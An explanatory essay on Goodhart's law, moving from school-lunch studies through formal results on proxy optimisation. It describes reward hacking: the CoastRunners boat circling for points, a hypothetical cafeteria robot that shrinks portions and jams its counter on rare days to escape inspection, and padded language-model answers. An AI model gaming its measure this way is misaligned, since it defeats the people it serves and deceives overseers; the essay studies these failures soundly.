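Before the 2012–13 school year, a lunch subsidised by the US Department of Agriculture could include any three of five components (meat or an alternative, grain, fruit, vegetables and milk). From that year, one of the three had to be a fruit or a vegetable for the school to claim reimbursement. The rule applied to what pupils took, which a cashier can check, and not to what they ate.

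Amin, Yon and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the National School Lunch Program on Fruit and Vegetable Selection*, measured what happened at two elementary schools in the north-eastern United States. They examined 498 trays before the change and 944 after it. The average amount of fruit and vegetables taken rose from 0.69 cups to 0.89, Amin and colleagues report, but the amount eaten fell from 0.51 cups to 0.45. Waste rose from 0.25 cups to 0.39. (These averages do not add up exactly, so the small fall in eating deserves some caution.)

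Under the rule, the share of trays with any fruit or vegetables rose from 84.3 to 97.5 per cent, according to the University of Vermont, where Amin did the research. The news service FERN reports that 12 per cent of pupils ate none of these foods under the rule, compared with 4 per cent before. The 4 per cent must refer only to pupils who had taken some, because about 16 per cent of the earlier trays had none. If the 12 per cent also refers only to pupils who had taken some, the share of all pupils who ate any fruit or vegetables rose from about 81 to about 86 per cent, although the average amount eaten fell.

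Cohen, Richardson and colleagues (2014) got more encouraging results in *Impact of the New U.S. Department of Agriculture School Meal Standards*, a study of 1,030 children at four schools in a low-income city district. Fruit selection rose by 23.0 per cent and children ate the same share of the fruit they took as before, so more children were eating fruit. Vegetable selection did not change, but vegetable consumption rose by 16.2 per cent.

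That last figure is easy to misread. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Healthy School Lunches Improve Kids' Habits* (2016) shows that it comes from a rise in the share of vegetables children ate, from 24.9 to 41.1 per cent of what they took. The increase is 16.2 percentage points, which means children ate about two-thirds more of each serving than before, though they still threw most of their vegetables away.

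Schwartz, Henderson and colleagues (2015), in *New School Meal Regulations Increase Fruit Consumption*, followed one year group at 12 schools from before the change until two years after it. The first four rows of the table are their figures, and the last two are rough calculations from those four, counting one serving for each pupil who took an item.

| | 2012 (before) | 2013 | 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
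| Pupils taking fruit | 54% | 71% | 66% |
| Share of that fruit eaten | 72% | 61% | 74% |
| Pupils taking a vegetable | 68% | 62% | 52% |
| Share of those vegetables eaten | 46% | 39% | 64% |
| Servings taken per 100 lunches | 122 | 132 | 118 |
| Servings eaten per 100 lunches | 70 | 67 | 82 |

In the first year the pupils took more and ate slightly less, like the children at Amin's two schools. In the second year they took slightly less than before the rule and ate more. On these estimates, someone who judged the lunches by servings taken would have been wrong in both years about whether pupils were eating more or less.

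The estimates are rough, however. The new rules also made servings of fruit and vegetables larger, so a serving in 2014 was more food than a serving in 2012. The rise in the share of vegetables eaten between those years was statistically significant, but the fall in how often students took vegetables was not, because schools varied so much in 2014.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things that can both be called "consumption". Amin's team reported the average number of cups eaten per tray. Cohen's study found no change in fruit consumption, but it measured the share of the fruit taken that was eaten. If that share stays constant when people take more fruit, they eat more fruit.

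Timing probably matters too. Amin collected her later data in the first year of the rule, and told WBUR's *Study* (2015) that older children were used to the previous system. Marissa Parisi of the campaign group Hunger Free Vermont objected in VTDigger (2015) that research from this transition could not represent schools in general. A food services director in the same article said that pupils had since become less resistant, and that he had needed to stop some of them taking too much pineapple. The second-year improvement in Schwartz's study fits this account, but timing can't be the whole explanation, because Cohen's team found children eating more vegetables in the first autumn.

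The schools and pupils also differed. Cohen's children were in grades 1 to 8, while Schwartz's year group went from fifth grade to seventh during the study and might have eaten more because they were older. Schwartz and colleagues reply that growing appetites would be expected to raise milk consumption too, and it stayed steady. They also suggest that pupils in low-income districts may accept new lunches more readily because they eat the school lunch every day. But the number taking the featured lunch fell from 502 to 373 over the study, and nobody recorded what the others ate. If the pupils who disliked the new food stopped taking it, the average share eaten would rise even if no child's eating had changed.

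The menu on the day could also shift the result, since Schwartz's team visited each school only once a year. Across the study, pupils ate 88 per cent of a fruit cup but 48 per cent of an apple, and 72 per cent of their potatoes but 38 per cent of their broccoli. Potatoes counted as vegetables, so a kitchen could have improved its vegetable figures by serving potatoes more often.

None of these three studies had comparison schools that kept the old rules. The government changed the rules on portion sizes, whole grains and calories at the same time, so the studies cannot isolate the effect of making children take a fruit or vegetable.

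### When taking and eating rise together

*Impact of school salad bars on fruit and vegetable selection* (Bean, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2025) had a stronger design. A large school district in the Mid-Atlantic region was installing salad bars one school at a time, so the researchers could compare seven schools that received one with seven similar schools still waiting. All 14 had to follow the fruit-or-vegetable rule throughout. The researchers photographed 6,623 trays, some before the salad bars opened and the rest four to six weeks after.

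At the schools with salad bars, pupils took 0.44 cups more fruit and vegetables than before and ate 0.36 cups more. At the schools still waiting for salad bars, the amount taken fell slightly and the amount eaten did not change. So pupils with salad bars ate about four-fifths of the extra they took, whereas pupils at the schools in Amin's study took 0.2 cups more but ate less overall.

The whole improvement in the combined figure came from fruit. Pupils at both groups of schools kept eating about a quarter of a cup of vegetables, so a manager who wanted them to eat more vegetables would have been wrong to treat the higher total as a success.

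Earlier research on salad bars makes it less certain that children eat what they choose and bin what a rule makes them take. Bean, Spalding and colleagues examined trays at two low-income schools before and a month after the schools got salad bars. According to the 2025 paper, pupils then chose more kinds of fruit and vegetables but served themselves smaller portions and ate less. That study had no comparison schools, so the newer result deserves more weight, but it comes from one district and a few weeks.

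Servings are only loosely connected to how much people eat, and the connection depends on what caused the extra servings. A cafeteria can get people to take more food with a rule, a wider choice or a different way of serving, and the same increase can lead to more food eaten or more thrown away.

### From eating to health

Measuring what children eat is much better than counting trays, but it still doesn't measure how well they are nourished. *Students choosing fat-free chocolate milk during school lunch consume more calories* is a study at two elementary schools in South Carolina, and the rest of its title lists more sugar, protein, minerals and vitamins. Whether those children had a better lunch depends on what they were short of, which can't be determined from how much milk they drank.

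The evidence on health is more limited. Bean and colleagues cite research linking each extra daily serving of fruit and vegetables to lower mortality in adults, but they did not follow their pupils' health. *A Historical Review of Changes in Nutrition Standards* describes several observational studies of school meals and children's weight. In one, children who took part in the breakfast programme tended to have a lower body mass index, while another found no significant relationship for breakfast or lunch. The children compared in such studies may differ in many other ways, including what they eat at home.

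Researchers also tend to measure what pupils are served or choose, rather than what they eat, because it costs less. The largest study that Pew Charitable Trusts describe covered more than 1.7 million lunches near Seattle, and found that pupils chose meals with 29 per cent more of certain key nutrients after the new standards took effect. It did not record what they ate, and weighing leftovers on that scale would have been an enormous job.

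### Nobody was maximising the trays

The 2012 rule gave schools a financial reason to put one serving of fruit or vegetables on each tray, but a second serving earned no extra reimbursement, so staff, unlike the robot, had no reason to keep giving fruit to a child who was throwing it away. The studies therefore cover only cases where nobody was trying hard to maximise servings.

That makes Amin's result more worrying for the manager than its size suggests. After people who wanted children to eat better introduced a modest requirement, children took more food but ate slightly less. This result was probably not typical, and the later studies give good reason to think better lunches can improve both. But a robot rewarded for the amount taken would have reason to prefer the salad bar to the compulsory apple only where the salad bar led children to take more food. The manager also could not rely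 on having seen servings and eating rise together in the past, because that happened with particular ways of raising the count, and the robot could use others.

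## Four ways a measure parts from its goal

A manager who has watched servings and eating rise together would like to use that regularity to control her kitchen. The economist Charles Goodhart warned about this kind of control in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. People now call his warning Goodhart's law and apply it to exam results, citation counts and AI systems. A measure can fail in several ways once someone aims at it, and some are much worse than others.

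### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Economists might find, for example, that spending rises and falls with the amount of money in circulation. If the government then tries to control spending by controlling money, banks and borrowers respond to the new policy, and the old relationship may no longer hold. Critics later used Goodhart's law to criticise the Thatcher government, which set targets for the money supply.

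The psychologist Donald Campbell described a similar idea, in versions that go back to 1969. According to Manheim, Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart, who found it independently. Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. While Goodhart's version is about a relationship that stops holding, Campbell's is about people who tamper with the number and damage the work itself.

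The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known wording in a 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit the wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and say Strathern made it popular. This version is easier to remember than Goodhart's sentence, but also stronger, because it leaves out "tend to". The stronger claim doesn't fit the robot's first sitting, when the count of servings was already its target and 50 more people than usual got lunch.

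None of these authors defined the law formally. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic model, someone who cannot act on the goal directly sets a threshold for the proxy and accepts only situations in which the proxy exceeds it. They describe four ways this can go wrong (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) and note that several often occur together.

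### The luckiest cafeteria

Suppose the manager's company runs 200 cafeterias and holds up the one with the most servings as a model for the rest. Its food is probably better than average, since good food attracts people, but it has probably also been lucky. Perhaps the sandwich shop across the road closed for repairs that month. This is *regressional* Goodhart. Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure selects partly for the goal and partly for the difference between the measure and the goal.

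A small sum shows how large the effect can be. Give each cafeteria a score, measured from the average, with two parts:

score = goal + error

The goal is how well the cafeteria feeds its diners, and the error is everything else that affects the count. Suppose both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 2 points and are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other.

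A cafeteria that scores 4 points above average might be 4 points above average on the goal with no error, have average food and an error of 4, or have 2 points of each. The even split is about 2.7 times as likely as either of the others, because under normal curves one large deviation is rarer than two moderate ones. The best estimate of the goal is therefore 2, half the score. In general, the goal's expected share of the score is its variance (the square of its standard deviation) divided by the sum of the two variances. If the count were more accurate, with an error half as widely spread as the goal, the share would rise from 50 to 80 per cent.

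The company should still choose this cafeteria, because it would expect a lower-scoring one to do worse on the goal. It will be disappointed only if it expects the full 4 points. If luck varies independently from month to month, next month's score will be 2 on average, and people will probably attribute the drop to something other than luck, such as the new head cook.

The robot faces the same problem if it tries ten menus for a day each and keeps the one with the most trays served. The winning menu may have won partly because rain kept people indoors that day. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the example of choosing basketball players by height. Tall players are better on average, but a team chosen for height will be less exceptional in basketball ability than in height.

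Manheim and Garrabrant call this form the most fundamental, because it is unavoidable whenever a measure is inexact. It is also the mildest, and it stretches Goodhart's original idea quite a lot. Selecting on the score does not change the relationship between score and goal in the sum.

### Portions nobody had seen before

When the manager decided to count servings, a serving was 400 grams of a varied meal, and a busy sitting produced about 200 of them. She had seen days when the cooks served somewhat more or fewer, but she had never seen a sitting with 400 half-portions or an evening when the robot pressed trays on people who were going home.

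*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In the first, the person who chose the measure relied on a simplified relationship that was accurate enough for ordinary values. If nourishment rises steeply with the first few hundred servings and then levels off, a straight line may fit ordinary days well, but the robot makes so many servings that the line fits badly. In the second, the relationship itself changes at some point. Each extra tray feeds somebody until every hungry person has one, and any further trays are thrown away. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

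Basketball shows how this form differs from the regressional one. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 2.72 metres tall. A coach who chose him for his height would have been more than mildly disappointed, because the pituitary disorder that made him so tall also left him needing leg braces and with little feeling in his legs and feet. He would have been a bad choice even if height and ability were closely related among almost everyone the coach had ever seen. A strong correlation in ordinary data is weak evidence about extreme cases, because the data include so few of them.

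The AI system that learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game, is a good recorded case. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, described it in 2016. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, which people normally do while racing to the finish. The system learned from the points alone. It found a lagoon and circled there, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the course, but scored on average about 20 per cent more than human players. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, cite it as a case in which a badly specified reward led to a poor outcome in practice.

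The score had been a reasonable guide to how well players raced when they were trying to race. The boat also fits the causal form, because it got its points without racing.

### More trays, same food

The manager may have trusted the count because her best kitchens used to have the highest counts. Good food drew crowds, which meant more trays, but handing out more trays does not improve the food. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts to change a measure, or something that influences it, and so breaks the connection that made the measure informative.

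If the company chooses a cafeteria for its high serving count, it will tend to get a good one, but if it orders a cafeteria to raise its count, the count may rise without the cafeteria getting any better. This form of the problem therefore arises when people intervene, and not when they only choose among cafeterias that nobody has interfered with.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three kinds of intervention that can cause it:

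- The robot can change the measure directly, for example by passing one tray back and forth in front of the sensor. Their own example is a teacher who alters test scores.
- It can act on a step between the goal and the measure. Good food normally raises the count by making people want to come in. The robot could bring them in by padlocking the vending machines.
- Someone can act on a shared cause. Suppose that fully staffed kitchens both cook better and serve faster, and the company fills every vacancy. The food and the counts improve, but differences in the count no longer show which kitchens are short of staff, so the count becomes less useful for telling good kitchens from bad ones.

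Filling the vacancies helped the diners, so a measure can lose some of its value without harm to anyone. This form also doesn't require a mistake about causes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind.

The nearest recorded case in a cafeteria is probably the American rule that required pupils to take a fruit or vegetable. When children choose fruit freely, many take it because they intend to eat it, so the amount taken is a fair guide to the amount eaten. The rule changed what they took but not what they liked, which may be why the children in Amin's study took more and ate slightly less.

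Padded answers from language models can have the same cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that informative answers tend to be both long and good, so that a program trained to grade answers learns to reward length.

### Someone who gains from the count

In *adversarial* Goodhart, unlike the cases so far, someone else with their own aims knows how the measure will be used and sets out to exploit it.

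Such a person needs no formal incentive. Suppose a supplier wants to sell more gravy and learns that the manager will keep whichever menu gets the most trays served. He arranges for three coach parties to stop for lunch on the day of the gravy menu. That menu gets the highest count, so the manager follows her rule and keeps it, and the supplier sells more gravy.

Manheim and Garrabrant treat separately the case where the person in charge creates the problem by paying people to raise the measure. If the manager offers the head cook a bonus for each tray, the cook has a new reason to raise the count, including in ways the manager never considered when choosing that measure. They call this a "cobra effect", after a story about British officials in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. Supposedly, people bred cobras to collect the bounty and India ended up with more snakes. Manheim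 and Garrabrant themselves call the situation "supposed", and it is safer to treat the story as a fable than as evidence.

A better case is Kelly, a dolphin at a marine research institute in Mississippi, whom *The Guardian* reported on in 2003. Her trainers gave the dolphins a fish for each piece of litter they brought from the pool. Kelly kept paper under a rock at the bottom and tore off a piece whenever a trainer came past. A small piece earned the same fish as a large one, so tearing up the paper got her more fish without making the pool any cleaner. The robot did much the same when it halved the portions. This is a journalist's account of what trainers saw, not an experiment. It shows how an incentive can change the thing being counted, though it doesn't establish how much Kelly understood.

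Whether the robot is also an adversary depends partly on the definition. If the manager trained it with a point for every tray, she gave it an aim it would not otherwise have had, much as the trainers did with Kelly. But the robot doesn't need to know anything about her or what she wanted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves the adversarial form for systems that actively manipulate the proxy. It says that the models in its 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, that later ones might, and that its results should be extended to them only with caution.

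### Why the tails of the error matter

In the calculation for the luckiest cafeteria, choosing the highest score still found good food. That result depends on how often very large errors occur. The *tail* of a distribution is the part far from its average. A normal distribution has a thin tail, in which very large values are much rarer than large ones. For example, fewer than 1 in 100 of the values more than 4 standard deviations above average are also more than 5 above it.

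A *power law* has a thick tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, plot results for a power law in which about 57 of every 100 values above 4 are also above 5. About 18 per cent of the values above any given point, however high, are more than double that point.

Suppose the counters in the company's cafeterias usually miss or add a few trays, but now and then one jams and records 40,000. If the company picks the cafeteria with the highest count, it will pick one with a jammed counter. The food there will be, on average, no better or worse than elsewhere, because a counter can jam in any kitchen. A very high score usually combines some real quality with some luck when errors are thin-tailed, but when they are thick-tailed, as here, it probably comes from a single enormous error.

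El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out what happens for several combinations of goal and error, assuming in each case that the two are independent. A "bounded" goal has a maximum, as nourishment presumably does.

| Goal | Error | Effect of stricter and stricter selection on the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising, though by less than the score |
| Bounded | Exponential (between the normal and the power law) | Rises, then stays level |
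| Bounded | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising, and the score becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Eventually suffers, but only under very strict selection |

If the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, the score and the goal can even become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Suppose the goal runs from 0 to 1 and the company considers only cafeterias that score at least 10. An excellent cafeteria, with a goal of 1, needs an error of at least 9 to qualify, while a terrible one, with a goal of 0, needs at least 10. Power-law errors above a high threshold tend to exceed it by a wide margin, and that margin grows with the threshold. With the power law from the paper's plots, the excellent cafeterias that qualify score 16 on average and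 the terrible ones about 16.7, so the company would do slightly better to prefer the lower scores among those that qualify.

A high correlation between measure and goal on ordinary days offers less protection than one might expect. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be. If the correlation is 0.9, selecting more strictly than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, the comparable limit under their formula is roughly one option in 50 billion. These figures are approximations, and when the goal also has a thick tail, selection may become counterproductive only when it is much stricter. In one of their examples, this happens at about the top one in four million.

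Even with normal errors, the correlation among the selected cafeterias shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter. The company gets a group of excellent cafeterias but can't tell from their scores which are best. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart. The measure has stopped being a good measure, as Strathern predicted, but making it a target was still a good idea.

### How bad is catastrophic?

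Kwa and colleagues reached similar results by a different route, with more general conditions. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently thicker tail, then as selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal approaches its ordinary average, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error's tail is thin enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value of the goal rises without limit.

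A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier essay from the same project, objected to the word "catastrophic". The commenter argued that ending up where you started isn't very bad, and that an AI company might even read the result as a guarantee that optimisation can do no harm. The authors replied that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a machine that learns a new task loses its ability at an old one. They added that the starting point may itself be bad. If a company trains a raw language model to behave well and the training achieves nothing, the model still doesn't behave well. They agreed that under their assumptions the goal cannot end up below its average, and said they thought extremal Goodhart was more important overall but had not been trying to model it.

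The paper also examines the penalty that developers use to keep a language model from changing too much while they train it on a reward model of people's preferences. This penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely the old and new models are to give each response. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the rewards have a thick tail, a model can earn an enormous average reward with almost no penalty. The cafeteria robot, for example, could behave like an ordinary cook on 999 days out of 1,000 and jam the sensor on the remaining day so that it records a million trays. This would raise its average by about 1,000 trays a day, but an inspector would seldom see it do anything unusual. The proof does not show that training would find such a strategy.

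They then looked for thick tails in two fairly small, openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a language model, and also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The score distributions mostly looked close to normal, with one ambiguous case, and the search found nothing extreme. These results don't rule out thick tails, because any search can cover only a tiny part of all possible text, and other reward models may differ.

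Kwa and colleagues' theorem implies that more optimisation should keep helping if errors are thin-tailed and independent of the goal. But earlier experiments on reward models had found that more optimisation can do harm. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

### When the error depends on the goal

If the error in the count were independent of how well diners are fed, a kitchen that overcounts by 1,000 trays would feed its diners as well, on average, as one that counts correctly. That is plausible for a jammed sensor, but not for the robot, because the easiest ways to get a huge count include serving tiny portions and handing trays to people who have already eaten.

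With normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence between the goal and the error changes the numbers but not the general result, provided that the goal varies more than the error. The goal's expected share of a very high score is (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*), where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* is the variance of the error and *c* is their covariance (a measure of how they move together). With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, the share is 80 per cent when the two are independent. If better kitchens tend to overcount, with *c* = 1, it falls to 71 per cent. If better kitchens tend to undercount, with *c* = −1, it rises to 100 per cent, so very high scores are accurate on average.

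Dependence is much more dangerous when tails are thick. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, errors tend to be larger where the goal is lower, and strict selection drives the goal down to its minimum. The goal falls faster when the tail is thinner, contrary to what the independent case would suggest. Doubling the threshold eventually cuts the expected goal to a quarter when their tail parameter is 3, and to a sixteenth when it is 5, which gives a thinner tail.

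El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that selecting for ever higher scores can make the expected goal worse without limit. In their example, the measure's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so an auditor who checked only those two figures would find the measure equally accurate for good and bad kitchens. The decline occurs because the error has a thicker tail where the goal is worse.

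El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever it has shown them. The measure underestimated how strongly the user would be drawn in. Across 100,000 versions of the system, its correlation with the user's true satisfaction was 0.8. The best version achieved a true satisfaction of 56,539, while the version that scored highest on the measure achieved 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a very bad option can score highest on a measure that correlates well with the goal.

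Smaller errors don't always help either. Kwa and colleagues imagine a measure that is perfectly accurate for unusually good and unusually bad options but has normally distributed errors for middling ones. The highest scores go almost entirely to middling options whose errors happen to raise their scores. If errors with the same distribution had affected every option, stricter selection would have found better and better ones.

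### What the sum leaves out

Writing a measure as goal plus error assumes very little, since the error can be defined as whatever is left when the goal is subtracted. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* makes this point and accepts that the strong assumption is that the error is independent of the goal. One critic of the essay thinks this independence is implausible in the cases people worry about most. Smiling faces are ordinarily a sign of happy people, but they would not be in a world full of artificial smiling faces. This is an example of the extremal form, which random noise describes poorly.

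Nobody observes the goal directly, so nobody observes the error in the count either. A manager's records of 200 ordinary days may include no day when the count was wildly wrong, and they would look much the same whether such days were impossible or rare.

The mathematics also assumes a choice from a fixed set of options. This fits a company comparing cafeterias better than it fits the robot, which can create options no cafeteria has tried. Many of the results hold only in the limit of extremely strict selection, but the manager needs to know whether to stop at 250 servings or at 400. The simplest version, with an independent error, also leaves out the budget. In that version, a larger error does not affect how well the goal is met, whereas the robot got its extra evening servings by giving up the fish and beans.

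## Why maximising a count starves what is not counted

Any kitchen with a fixed budget has to trade the number of servings against what goes into each one. An invented example shows what happens when the robot maximises only the number of servings.

Suppose the manager gives the robot $1,000 a day, and there are more hungry people than it can feed, so somebody eats every tray. Each serving costs $0.50 for labour and fuel plus *i* dollars for ingredients. It gives the diner *i* / (*i* + 1) units of nutrition, where one unit is a perfect meal. A dollar of ingredients gives half a unit, and $3.50 gives 0.78. Nutrition never reaches one unit however much the robot spends, and each extra dollar adds less than the one before, because the first dollar's worth of food does a hungry person more good than the fifth.

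The robot spends the whole budget, so the number of servings determines how much it can spend on each one (servings × (0.50 + *i*) = 1,000). Total nutrition is the number of servings times the nutrition in each. The last two columns of the table show how much total nutrition would rise if the robot spent one more dollar on either extra servings of the same quality or better ingredients for the existing servings.

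| Servings | Ingredients per serving | Total nutrition | Gain from $1 more on servings | Gain from $1 more on ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | $3.50 | 194 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 828 | $0.71 | 343 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1,429 | $0.20 | 238 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 1,818 | $0.05 | 87 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | $0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The kitchen starts with 250 generous meals. At that point, a dollar spent on extra servings adds about four times as much nutrition as a dollar spent on richer ingredients, so the robot helps by making the meals plainer and feeding more people. Cutting ingredients from $3.50 to $2.50 a tray lowers each tray's nutrition by about 8 per cent, but the robot can serve a third more trays, and total nutrition rises from 194 to 238. Such cuts keep helping until about 828 servings, where a dollar adds the same nutrition either way and the total peaks at 343.

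Beyond the peak, the robot moves money from where it does more good to where it does less. At 1,818 servings, cutting ingredients from 5 cents to 4 cents per tray pays for 34 more trays, a 2 per cent increase, but removes nearly a fifth of each tray's nutrition. The robot makes the cut anyway because its count goes up. At 2,000 servings, it spends the whole budget on labour and fuel and serves empty trays.

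This happens without luck, a faulty counter or diners who throw food away. The count and the nutrition diverge because both depend on the same money. (Total nutrition is itself a debatable goal. At the peak each diner gets 0.41 units instead of 0.78, so a manager who wanted everyone to have a proper meal would want the robot to stop sooner.)

### Russell's remark and a theorem

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, described the general pattern. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

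Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem based on the same idea. Their model describes the state of the world with a list of numbers, one for each *feature* that a person cares about. In the cafeteria, the features are the number of servings and the money spent on ingredients for each serving. *True utility* is the state's value to the person, which here is total nutrition. It depends on every feature and increases with each one if the others stay the same. *Proxy utility* is the state's value by the measure the person gave the machine, here the count of servings. It depends on only some of the features, and the rest are called *unmentioned features*.

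Limited resources restrict what the robot can do. A cost function rules out states that would use more than is available, and increasing any feature raises the cost. Each feature also has a lower bound, which for ingredients is zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume very little about how the robot searches, except that it continues until proxy utility is as high as these limits allow.

They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound in that state. To see why, suppose the robot has stopped with 5 cents of ingredients still on each tray. It could cut this slightly without lowering the count, since the count does not include ingredients, and spend the money saved on more servings. That would raise the count, so a robot that maximises the count would not have stopped there. The same reasoning applies to any unmentioned feature above its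 lower bound.

Adding features to the proxy does not change this as long as at least one is still missing. If the manager saw the empty trays and added ingredients to the robot's score, the robot would save money on something else she hadn't mentioned, such as cleaning.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and the community's wellbeing. True utility is the sum of the four, and because users' attention is limited, the sum of the four squares cannot exceed 100. True utility is highest, at 20, when each feature is 5. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, partly because the community's wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises this proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found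 that using any other pair of features as the proxy also eventually led to a loss of true utility.

The theorem describes where the robot ends up but not how quickly it gets there, and in the example the first few hundred extra servings did good. The theorem also depends on features competing for resources. If a friendly greeting uses no resources and doesn't slow the queue, the robot has no reason to drop it.

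On the other hand, the theorem covers proxies built from features that nobody values for their own sake. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the proof requires only that proxy utility rise with the features it includes. The theorem therefore applies to a manager who cares only about nourishment and counts servings because, in her experience, the two go together. Neth suggests that this helps to explain why such correlations disappear when someone optimises hard for the proxy. The robot takes resources away from nourishment, which its goal leaves out, to increase the number of servings.

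### When the minimum does harm

Cutting a feature to its minimum can be the right choice. Suppose the manager also likes flowers on the tables, but always values a dollar spent on food twice as much as a dollar spent on flowers. The best budget then includes no flowers. A robot that maximised food alone would choose the same budget, even if nobody had told it about flowers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that the outcome their theorem describes may be optimal.

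We need a further assumption to conclude that people are worse off when the unmentioned features fall to their minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use one called *compactness*. It implies that, for any required level of true utility, the states that meet it within the available resources are bounded in every direction. If someone keeps changing the world in one direction, it eventually requires too many resources or falls below the required level. They show that this holds, given some technical conditions, when each additional unit of a feature adds less utility relative to the resources it requires.

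Under this assumption, they prove that maximising an incomplete proxy can push true utility below any given level, provided that the lower bound of an unmentioned feature is low enough. The budget example shows how the proof works, with the starting nutrition of 194 as the level. Of all the affordable lunches that reach 194, the one with the most servings has about 1,556, with 14 cents of ingredients in each. If the robot can spend less than 14 cents per serving, it can make more servings than that. No affordable lunch with more servings reaches 194, so the robot's lunch must fall short. In the general case, compactness guarantees that the acceptable states have a highest proxy score, which the robot can then exceed.

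Neth thinks compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it does not establish that the lower bounds are low enough for harm. In his example, true utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, the cost of each doubles with every extra unit, and the proxy is happiness alone. The best achievable state has about 3.3 of each. If the world starts with 3 of each (6 in total), a machine that maximises happiness ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so people lose. If the world starts with 2 of each (4 in total), the machine ends in the same state but people gain slightly, because it runs out of beauty to give up before it has done any overall harm. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not guarantee harm.

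Compactness is too strong because it excludes any measure of true utility that has a lowest possible value. Total nutrition is such a measure, since it cannot fall below zero. If the standard for an acceptable lunch is zero nutrition, every affordable lunch meets it, and compactness does not allow the acceptable lunches to be the same as the affordable ones. Yet 2,000 empty trays are obviously a failure. Neth adds that compactness can hold on one scale of utility and fail on another that ranks every state in the same order, which is awkward because changing the scale doesn't make any lunch better or worse.

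He proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if every state with the highest achievable true utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy then leads to something short of the best, because it pushes all the unmentioned features to their lower bounds.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound today, and every achievable state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

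Both hold in the cafeteria if the robot can cut ingredients to zero. The best lunch uses 71 cents of ingredients per serving, and any lunch with no ingredients is worse than the one the kitchen started with.

Neth defends Minimal Balance by imagining the features as people bargaining over fixed resources. The proxy represents only some of them, and he finds it plausible that the best settlement would leave something for at least one of those it leaves out. He defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already somewhat balanced, so people who can't measure everything that matters shouldn't change it radically. His example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department may gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant. But if its papers had the least possible significance, it would be less successful than it is today, however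 many it published.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, because little is left to prove once we know that the robot will cut ingredients to the minimum and that every lunch with minimal ingredients is worse than today's. But it does give the manager a practical way to check a goal, by asking whether she would prefer today's lunch to one with the least food the robot can put on a tray, served to as many people as the budget allows. She only has to compare two lunches, so she doesn't need a formula for nutrition or even a numerical scale, though she can't ask the question about a feature that hasn't occurred to her.

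### Floors and two kinds of loss

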